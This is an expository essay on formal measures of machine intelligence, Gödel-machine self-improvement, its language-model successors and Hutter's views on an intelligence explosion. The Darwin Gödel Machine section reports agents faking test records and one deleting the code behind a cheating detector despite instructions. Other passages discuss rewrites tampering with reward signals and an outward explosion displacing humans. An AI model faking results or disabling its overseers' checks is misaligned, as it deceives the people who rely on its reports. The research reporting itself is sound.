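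Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 0.25. A generalist earns 0.9 in each and scores 0.9 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64), or about 0.295. The generalist scores higher even though it is slightly worse at the specialist's task. It would score lower than the specialist if it earned less than about 0.76 in each environment, because the simplest one has 76 per cent of the total weight.

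A version of AIXI without discounting, limited to environments with bounded rewards, gets the highest possible score by construction. Legg describes its score as an upper bound on the intelligence of all future machines, however powerful their hardware.

Legg checked the formula on simple agents whose order of intelligence seems obvious. The weakest acts at random. A better one records which action has been best rewarded after each observation. A third also remembers the previous cycle, so it can succeed in an environment that rewards the agent only when it changes its action every time. A fourth looks two rewards ahead and learns to use the slide. Legg argued that each would generally outscore the one before, but he didn't calculate the scores. He said the order of more complex agents is usually hard to determine. He couldn't place humans on the scale either. Much of the brain is specialised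 for signals from the human senses, so he wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs.

### A different reference machine, a different winner

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. Suppose that on a second machine the same three environments have complexities of 1, 6 and 7 bits:

| Reference machine | Complexities | Weights | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
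|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 4 and 6 bits | 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 | 0.25 | 0.295 |
| Second | 1, 6 and 7 bits | 1/2, 1/64, 1/128 | 0.5 | 0.471 |

The specialist now scores higher, though neither agent has changed. On the second machine, the simplest environment has over 95 per cent of the weight. Changing machines can alter each weight only by a limited factor, but here a change of at most two bits in each environment's complexity, or a factor of four in its weight, was enough to reverse the ranking.

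Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in 2007. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between two of these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggested to Legg that agents keep their memories from one test environment to the next, so that an intelligent agent could adapt to the machine's bias.

In 2015, Hutter himself, with Leike, showed how serious the problem could be. They used their dogmatic priors, which make AIXI follow any computable policy one chooses. AIXI has the top score on its own reference machine, so a policy that it follows almost exactly must have nearly the top score there too, however useless the policy is. They used the same method to show that AIXI can score close to the minimum on a different machine, and they called the measure "entirely subjective".

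Some evidence suggests that ordinary reference machines cause less trouble. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a working test that draws random programs from one simple reference machine. The test behaved sensibly, and minor changes to the machine had little effect on the results. This is encouraging because it was the first machine the researchers tried, but it was also the only one.

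The two findings are compatible, since Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived. If one agent beat another on every simple machine researchers tried, the result would probably be meaningful. But there is no agreed rule for which machines are simple enough, so anyone who claims that one agent has more universal intelligence than another has to say which machine the comparison uses.

### Why should simple environments count for more?

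David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. Roughly, it means that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. For example, if every sequence of 1,000 bits counts equally, a predictor that has seen 999 ones in a row gains nothing from noticing the pattern, because the last bit is as likely to be 0 as 1. Some critics concluded that a universal measure of intelligence was impossible.

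Legg replied that the theorem assumes equal weights, which his measure doesn't use. On any ordinary reference machine, 1,000 ones have a shorter program than 999 ones and a zero, so the predictor that noticed the pattern does better on average. His reply shows that the theorem doesn't apply to his measure, but leaves open whether simplicity deserves the extra weight.

Legg and Hutter defend the weighting by appealing to Occam's razor. They say people generally regard following it as rational, and that intelligence tests reward it, because the "correct" next item in a series is the one that continues the simplest pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way. The evidence from intelligence tests is limited, because it shows that the people who write the tests value simplicity but doesn't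 show that simple explanations are more often true.

Legg uses a game to distinguish intelligence from success. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes every time, and in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The measure includes this game, but it gives more weight to the simpler version in which nobody is shot, so sensible players still score higher on average.

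Under this weighting, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score lower than a program that can only learn to predict endless zeros or endless ones. If each constant sequence took 10 bits to describe and chess took 500, each sequence would have a weight of about 0.001 and chess a weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Legg admits that this is counterintuitive, but says it happens only with artificial specialists, since any person who can play chess can also recognise a row of zeros.

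*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) generalizes the objection. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those at or below 100 bits. Running a company or designing a drug presumably has a complexity far above 100 bits. Two machines could therefore have nearly the same universal intelligence but differ enormously in what they can do in the world.

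### Can an agent be intelligent if it only seeks reward?

Some critics say that an agent that can't choose its own goals is merely a powerful optimiser. Legg answers that people may not choose their deepest goals either. Someone who decides to become a scientist or a rock star may be acting on an evolved drive for status. He offers this as one possible explanation and doesn't defend the evolutionary psychology behind it. He thinks it is probably a good idea for people to set a machine's main goal.

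The physical universe doesn't supply rewards, so something must also interpret events as good or bad for the agent. If the agent controlled that interpretation, it could give itself the maximum reward forever, which Legg compares to a person taking the perfect drug. He says a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, but for convenience he makes it part of the environment. The score then counts all reward the agent receives, including reward for things nobody wanted.

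### A definition that nobody can compute

Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a definition first and a test later. They compare their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians define an infinite random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, though nobody can check this completely. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all but had an obvious pattern.

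Examiners could use the formula to build an approximate test by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting the results by program length. They could also work upwards from the shortest programs, but would then have to reset the agent's memory between tests, because the agent might otherwise learn their order.

An earlier test, the 1998 C-Test by the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, avoided incomputability by using a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. In one question, with a complexity of 9, the series is a, d, g, j, and the next letter is m. In a harder one, with a complexity of 12, the series is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the next letter is g, because two series alternate. The C-Test gave plausible results when people took it, but it covers only prediction and similar puzzles,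 and Legg and Hutter wanted to test agents that act.

### Does the score match what people mean by intelligence?

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Both argued that something can behave intelligently without real intelligence or understanding. A big enough table could earn a high universal intelligence score.

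Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent works by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided it succeeds in a wide range of environments. The score already reflects understanding, creativity or consciousness if these improve performance, and Legg and Hutter consider them irrelevant to their aim of building powerful machines if they make no difference to it.

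They expect the everyday meaning of "intelligence" to change as machines improve. They recall that the astronomer Simon Newcomb accepted that aeroplanes moved through the air at great speed but denied that they were flying, since birds did something quite different. Everyone else extended the word "flying" to cover aeroplanes.

This reply works for someone who wants to know what a machine can do, and most questions about danger are of that kind. It doesn't help someone asking whether the machine has a mind, because Legg and Hutter chose to leave that question out, so their formula can't be evidence either way.

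Another objection is that people can be intelligent without being able to show it. Stephen Hawking would have remained highly intelligent without his wheelchair and speech computer, although he could have achieved very little. Legg answers that calling people intelligent means that some reasonable test would reveal their intelligence. A blind person may need a spoken test, and a bored child may need a reward. The formula must allow for this too, because an agent's score depends partly on how the examiner connects it to the environments.

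### Why very general predictors must be complex

AIXI has a short definition, but no computer can run it. In chapter 5 of his thesis, Legg asked whether a computable program could be both very general and simple. He considered only programs that predict bits, and allowed them unlimited time, memory and data. In his terms, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. For example, a random string of a million bits that repeats forever has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it. Legg proved, however, that any predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of roughly n bits or more.

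His proof starts from the program that runs a predictor and contradicts its every prediction. That program is only slightly longer than the predictor. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, so the sequence must have a complexity above n bits. The program that generates it must therefore be longer than n bits, so the predictor can't be much shorter than n bits.

Such predictors exist, and they needn't be much longer than n bits. Legg's construction includes the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. The predictor runs all the programs until that many have produced enough bits, then bases its prediction on one that matches the data so far. No general method can calculate this number, so the construction proves that the predictor exists but doesn't show how to write it.

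Legg then showed that beyond a certain n, mathematicians can't prove that any particular program is one of these predictors. His argument is related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Legg's argument uses a program that searches through every possible proof in such a system until it finds a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of up to n bits, then prints that predictor and stops.

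The search program needs to contain only the system's rules and the number n. Suppose the rules and the search procedure take 1,000 bits, and n is 10,000, which takes about 20 bits to write down. If the search succeeded, this 1,020-bit program would completely describe the predictor. But the predictor must have a complexity of roughly 10,000 bits, so the search never succeeds and the proof doesn't exist. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, no such proof exists once n is on the order of 1,000.

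He extended both results to agents that act, since an agent that plans for future reward has to predict it. He concluded that work on very general algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prove that a highly general machine will work before switching it on.

The theorem covers only a very demanding property, success on every sequence up to a given complexity. Engineers could still prove narrower guarantees or find a good predictor by trial and error. Legg also traced the difficulty to sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute. If some program reaches the nth bit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n, the sequence can be learned by a single short predictor that works for every sequence of this kind, though it would need an impossible amount of computing power. If the real world contains only such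 sequences, the main obstacle to a general predictor is computing power, and the program itself could be simple.

### AGI, superintelligence and universal AI in 2026

Legg and Hutter returned to their measure in *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with twelve colleagues at Google DeepMind. It appeared in June 2026, and a later revision cites results from that November. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the Legg-Hutter score literally. They use it to picture intelligence as a continuous scale, and describe three regions of it:

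- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Present systems are already superhuman at many things, so the first AGI will be too.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that interest people. This excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.
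- **Universal AI** is the end of the scale, which AIXI represents. Real machines can approach it but never reach it.

A system that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between AGI and superintelligence. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, the system would have to surpass the results of 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

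The imaginary experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without such a limit, the standard would rise as people's tools improved, and the experts could even pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

Nobody can stage this contest, so the threshold is a thought experiment. The formula can't replace it because nobody has calculated the score of a median person or of a large group of experts. Genewein and colleagues say that the problem of measuring general intelligence above the human level with any finite set of tests is still unsolved.

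They also considered calling a machine superintelligent only if a large group of people could add nothing to its performance. They decided against this "human obsolescence" definition, partly because it invites a misunderstanding. Even if people could no longer improve its work, the machine would still need them to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

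## The Gödel machine and provable self-improvement

Legg and Hutter's measure ranks agents by intelligence but doesn't cover how an agent could become more intelligent. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that would do so by rewriting its own code. The program may change any part of itself, including the part that decides on changes, but only after proving that the change is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

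Schmidhuber's group had let programs rewrite themselves before. In the 1990s, its success-story algorithm periodically undid any self-made changes that had not led to faster reward. That method judges a change by trying it, which isn't always possible, because a machine with only one lifetime can't spend all of it testing one way of behaving and then choose another. A proof can show that a change is worthwhile before the machine makes it.

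### The parts of the machine

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One is a solver, which deals with the environment and collects reward. It can be any existing learning method, even a poor one, because the machine can replace it later. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are useful.

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements the machine accepts without proof. Besides the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability, the axioms describe:

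- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the initial software, including the proof searcher
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only that some computable probability distribution generates it
- the rewards and costs of events, such as a penalty when a robot bumps into an obstacle
- the utility function, which is the quantity the machine has to maximise

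Schmidhuber points out that a program can include code that prints the whole program, so software can contain a full description of itself, even though this may seem circular.

His standard utility function is the expected total reward from the present until the end of the machine's life:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by probability. Designers could choose another formula, such as the reward in the worst case. The cost of searching for proofs counts too.

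The searcher runs programs that write proofs, instead of going through all proofs in order of length. It gives more time to programs with a higher starting probability, which are usually the shorter ones. Suppose one of these programs has a probability of 1/1,024 and needs 1,000 steps to write a useful proof. The searcher works in rounds, each with twice as many steps as the last. Round 20 has about a million steps, and this program gets 1,024 of them, so it finishes. All the rounds up to that point take at most about two million steps, or roughly 2,000 times as many as running that program alone.

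This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, but it doubles whenever the program's starting probability halves, so it can be extremely large. Hutter's AIXItl also relies on a proof searcher but can never modify it, whereas a Gödel machine can replace its searcher with a faster one if it can prove that the replacement is worthwhile.

### How a rewrite happens

1. A proof-writing program puts a candidate for the machine's new software in a reserved part of memory.
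2. It builds a proof line by line. It can only add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record what some part of memory contains, so no invalid step can get in.
3. The machine checks whether the last line is a "target theorem". This theorem names a time t and states that u is higher if the machine switches to the candidate at t than if it doesn't.
4. If the proof is complete and t has not yet passed, the machine commits itself, waits for t and hands control to the new software. The new software may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

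If the machine doesn't switch, its present software will keep searching and may find a better rewrite. A candidate rewrite therefore has to beat both the present solver and everything the search would otherwise lead to.

The rewrites can be drastic. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine with a 100-year life might spend ten years building faster hardware. A machine that does best by pressing the same lever forever might delete its proof searcher, because searching for proofs would only slow it down.

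### An example with one rewrite

Suppose a machine has 100 hours left, earns 10 units of reward an hour and can rewrite itself only once. For simplicity, it earns nothing while it searches or rewrites. It has found rewrite A, which takes 5 hours and raises its reward to 12 units an hour. It would find rewrite B after another 10 hours of searching, and B takes effect at once and raises its reward to 20 units an hour.

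| Choice | Hours spent earning | Units an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop searching and change nothing | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Switch to A now | 95 | 12 | 1,140 |
| Search for 10 more hours, then switch to B | 90 | 20 | 1,800 |

A machine that compared A only with its present earnings would switch to A, gain 140 units and lose the chance to gain 800. Before switching, the Gödel machine has to prove that A is worth more than continuing to search. This claim is false, since 1,140 is less than 1,800, so if the machine's axioms are true it will never find a proof. It keeps searching and reaches B, without needing to know beforehand that B exists.

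Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite that passes this test is "globally optimal", meaning it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already contains this comparison. He assumes that the utility function can be written as a formula and that the axioms are consistent. Inconsistent axioms would prove every statement, including that any given rewrite is useful.

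In practice the axioms also have to be true. If they wrongly implied that A raised earnings to 25 units an hour, the machine could prove that A was worth 2,375 units and would switch to it.

Whether a rewrite is globally optimal also depends on the machine's own searcher. If the searcher would never have reached B, A could count as globally optimal even though B exists. But to switch to A, the machine would have to prove that its search wouldn't turn up anything better. If it couldn't, it would keep searching while A lost value. After 70 wasted hours, A would no longer be worth making, because 25 hours at 12 units with A and 30 hours at 10 without it both come to 300. The machine might therefore never rewrite itself, even though the theorem guarantees that any rewrite it makes is a good one.

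The axioms may give only a probability of finding B, for instance because the search depends on data that haven't arrived yet. If the search fails, the machine can still switch to A after 10 hours and earn 85 × 12 = 1,020. Searching is then better if the probability of finding B is above about 15 per cent.

If the machine could rewrite itself twice, it could install A and then B. That would leave 85 hours at 20 units, or 1,700, still worse than waiting. But if A also made the searcher faster, so that finding B took 4 hours instead of 10, the total would be 91 × 20 = 1,820, and A would be worth installing at once. The target theorem counts this benefit automatically, because it compares whole futures, including all later rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore sees no need for a separate system to improve the way the machine improves itself.

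### Do goals survive self-improvement?

A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function only if it can prove that the change is useful according to the old one. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that the machine might install a bogus function that gives huge rewards for nothing. Suppose a new function credited the machine in the example with a million units an hour for standing idle. That future would be worth 0 under the old function, so the machine could not prove the switch useful.

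The machine therefore keeps its goals unless changing them would serve those goals, as it might if someone reliably rewarded the machine for adopting different ones. This makes the Gödel machine one of the clearest arguments that a system could improve itself enormously and still pursue its original aim.

The same rule preserves mistakes in the utility function. If the designers leave out something important, the function provides no reason to add it, and a rewrite that added it would still have to pass a test based on the faulty function. The standard function counts reward signals, so a rewrite that tampered with their source could also pass. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the machine that accepts any rewrite that provably does not lower its utility. That version could delete a safety feature that had no effect on its utility.

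### Useful proofs may be out of reach

Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites may have no proof that they are useful, and others may have proofs too long to find in the machine's lifetime. Legg showed that beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians can't prove that very general predictors are general, which suggests that rewrites that produce powerful programs are especially likely to have this problem.

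Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore improvements it can't prove. He replies that people face the same limits, so if no proof exists "then humans cannot do much either". He also dismisses an objection based on Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. He argues that the theorem covers infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Some proofs should also be easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is probably worth a moment's rewriting, whatever the exact gain.

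The reply about human limits is weak, since people adopt improvements without proof all the time. Engineers try a change and keep it if it works. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programs that write software using a language model. A tool for running tests, which seems an obvious improvement to such a program, may suit one setup but confuse the model in another. A better theorem prover alone wouldn't solve this problem, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a language model will respond to a new tool.

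### Trusting a successor

A second objection comes from Löb's theorem, which the German mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any statement P, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true.

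Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to machines that build their successors. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design fails because of Löb's theorem.

Suppose a machine that acts only on proofs is considering a successor that does the same. It can't check every future decision in advance, so it might instead reason that the successor will make a change only after proving it useful, so the change will be useful. To draw that conclusion, the machine must trust everything the successor proves. If both use the same axioms, the machine would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable, which it can't do.

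A machine can sometimes trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Adding a rule of self-trust is also dangerous. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the "procrastination paradox", in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Each day the agent reasons that tomorrow's version will act only if it has proved that the task will get done. It trusts that proof and concludes that it can safely wait, and tomorrow's version reasons the same way.

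Schmidhuber's paper doesn't mention Löb's theorem, but he does address the related question of what stops later rewrites from being destructive. He answers that the first proof must already show that the rewrite is useful given all the changes that follow. His answer specifies what the machine must prove but doesn't show that it can. The comparison in the target theorem helps in some cases. If a new searcher finds the same proofs in the same order but faster, the machine may be able to show, without assuming that the proofs are true, that the new searcher will do at least as well as the old one. This is harder if the new searcher uses a different order or makes changes that the old one would never have found.

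Another reply is that real agents should reason in probabilities. Schmidhuber noted that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine could treat its theorems only as very probably true. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löb obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch first results on this for agents that maximise expected utility. The objection is therefore serious for a Gödel machine that requires certainty, but it doesn't show that stable self-improvement is impossible.

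### The Darwin Gödel Machine

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had found a feasible way to build a self-rewriting solver of this kind until language models became capable enough to edit software. The systems that followed take the name "Gödel machine" and the idea of a program that edits itself from Schmidhuber, but they test whether a change is an improvement instead of proving it.

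Zhang and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI, built the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model stays fixed, and the agent changes only the code around it. The system repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but any agent can be.
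2. A language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and promising children go on to attempt more.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The archive keeps the search from getting stuck on a design that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

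Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software. On Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Progress soon slowed in a run where the first agent made all the changes, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements.

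Some of the gain came from selecting agents that happened to do well on the test. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full set. The improvement was still real, because the SWE-bench agent also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9 per cent, and worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5 per cent.

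Zhang and colleagues also found that the language model sometimes wrote a fake record of software tests that had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the agent later read the record and treated the tests as passed.

The researchers then asked the system to reduce these fabrications. They inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and their detector looked for fake copies of the markers in the model's text. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of a possible 2 without cheating. Another scored the full 2 after two modifications, but it had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector therefore found no fake markers, though the fabrications continued. The researchers discovered the cheating by reading the record of changes. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the detector's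 code.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's group, now at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, released its own version in October 2025. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's test score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. They judge each agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

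Suppose agent X passes 30 of 50 tests, and its two children pass 10 and 11. Agent Y passes 20 of 50, and its two children pass 30 and 34. X scores higher than Y, at 60 per cent against 40, but X's clade (X and its children) has passed 51 of 150 tests, or 34 per cent, while Y's has passed 84, or 56 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose Y to produce the next child.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the best score among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, they are 0.51 and 0.41.

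With the same starting agent and number of tests, the results were:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 hours | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 hours | 30.5% | 347 hours |

The saving in time is substantial, but the difference in SWE-bench scores is two tasks out of 60. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved a stronger starting agent from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also describe its design as "human-level", because the resulting agent matched the best human-designed agents on a related benchmark. With the same language model, it solved 49.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 47.6 per cent for the leading human design. On the tasks not used in the search, the figures were 40.1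 and 39.6 per cent, a difference of one task.

The group also proved that a system that knew the true long-term value of every clade could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that each rewrite takes the same resources and that proofs take none. These assumptions remove the whole difficulty in the 100-hour example, where searching used up time in which the machine could have earned reward. The theorem also doesn't cover the real system's situation, in which it has only an estimate of each clade's value.

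Wang and colleagues report no cheating, but some of the changes surprised them. One agent rewrote itself to make several modifications whenever it was told to make one. Others saved records of their edits inside records of earlier edits, which the researchers found "mind-bending" to read.

### What testing gives up

Unlike a test, which covers only the tasks it includes, a proof covers the machine's whole future, as far as its axioms describe it. The 2025 systems also depend on resetting the environment after each attempt, so a bad rewrite wastes only some computing time. An agent acting in the real world may be unable to undo the damage from a bad rewrite.

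Replacing proof with testing also removes the argument that a system's goals will survive self-modification. A Gödel machine must justify each change by its existing utility function, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps any modified copy, or child, that can still edit code, and favours those with high benchmark scores. A child could lose a property that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as respect for a user's instructions, and still become the parent of many others. Zhang and colleagues warn that such faults could grow over successive generations.

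But requiring a proof wouldn't have prevented the cheating with the markers. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the detector's score could have proved that deleting the markers was useful. That failure came from the choice of objective, which both designs leave to people.

Both new systems ran in sandboxes, sealed environments that limit what a program can affect. Neither could retrain its language model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the procedure that selected parents. Schmidhuber's design has no such fixed part, though some other systems come closer to it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent (2024), which predates both new systems, and Hyperagents (2026) can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

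## Hutter and Schmidhuber on an intelligence explosion and the place of humans

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an exact design for a machine that improves itself, but its mathematics does not specify how fast it would improve. Hutter and Schmidhuber have both written about how fast such a process might run and what would then happen to people.

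### When does growth become infinite?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a singularity, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence to far above the human level. A singularity, in the mathematical sense, happens when a measurable quantity becomes infinite in a finite time.

In 1985 Solomonoff published a model in which research by machines leads to a singularity in computing speed. Hutter finds this the most compelling argument that a singularity will occur. In the model, computing speed doubles after every two years of research work, and machines as capable as human researchers take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on, for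 a total of 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 4 years.

| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Years elapsed if each doubling takes half as long as the last | Years elapsed if each takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 20 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.999996 | 40 |

When the intervals halve, growth is hyperbolic, and the speed at each doubling is 4/(4 − t) times its starting value, where t is the number of years elapsed. The tenth doubling comes about 34 hours before the end of the fourth year, and the twentieth about two minutes before it. If every doubling takes two years, growth is still enormous but exponential, so the speed is finite at every date.

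Growth can accelerate forever without a singularity. If the doublings took 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year, 1/2 a year and so on, each would be quicker than the last, but the total time would increase without limit. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use "singularity" for almost any rapid takeoff, including ones that never reach infinity.

The model assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work and that faster computers speed up all of it. If each doubling needed twice as much work as the last, the extra speed would cancel the extra work, and every doubling would take two years. If each doubling also needed six months of factory construction that nobody could speed up, the intervals would shrink towards six months, and growth would again become exponential.

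Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a true singularity. But today's computers are so far from the physical limits that he thinks turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would be close enough. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks superhuman machines could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. By his estimates, growth has sped up sharply twice before, but that is weak evidence that it will do so again.

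Hutter thinks the process is most plausibly stopped by people deciding against it, but he doesn't consider this very likely. Technology and market forces are hard to resist politically, as the slow progress on climate change shows, and he thinks the point of no return may already have passed.

### A faster mind may not be a better one

Solomonoff's model is about speed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

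Hutter explores the difference between speed and intelligence by imagining a society of simulated minds, perhaps scans of human brains, living in a virtual world. He calls them insiders, and the ordinary humans watching them outsiders. If the computer running this world became 1,000 times faster, an 80-year life inside would take 29 days of outside time. But the insiders' surroundings would speed up as much as their thoughts, so they would notice nothing unless they looked out and saw the outside world slow down. They would be no more intelligent than before. If the speed followed Solomonoff's hyperbolic curve, they could live through an endless future in four years of outside time.

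Outsiders would find the insiders too fast to follow. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because an efficient society compresses its information, and perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter concludes that neither group would necessarily witness an intelligence explosion, even if one took place.

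This depends on speeding up everything inside equally. If only the minds get faster, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. Extra time stops helping once they have learned all they can from the information available. A chess player given an hour for each move instead of a minute will usually play better, but more time won't help anyone guess coin tosses. Hutter accepts that there is no clear boundary between speed and intelligence, since AIXI turns unlimited computing power into the best possible decisions.

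The outsiders' safety depends less on this distinction than on where the computers get their materials. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever more efficient computers, and outsiders can watch from a distance as they might watch a black hole. In an outward explosion, the virtual world converts more and more matter into computers, so outsiders have to compete for resources with minds superior to their own, even if nobody inside hates humans. They could flee for a time, but the expansion might approach the speed of light, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence". Hutter observes that computing is now growing both inward and outward, since people are building better computers and more of them.

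### Does intelligence have a ceiling?

In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, intelligence would have an obvious limit, because no player can do better than perfect play. Chess also has a limit, but in practice players can only get closer to it. Hutter argues that the real world may be like chess, with AIXI's universal intelligence score as the limit.

Whether this rules out infinite intelligence depends on the scale. Suppose perfect chess scores 1 and programs improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, with each gain smaller than the last. Measured by 1/(1 − score), the same programs improve from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and perfect play is infinitely good. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess. He adds that tiny differences near the top might still decide which agent survives or takes power, as split seconds decide a race.

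The existence of a ceiling also doesn't show how far below it people are. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the top but can't rule it out. There is no human score, and every score depends on the reference machine, so we can't use the theory to determine how far machines could surpass us, which is what matters to the outsiders.

### Four routes and seven obstacles

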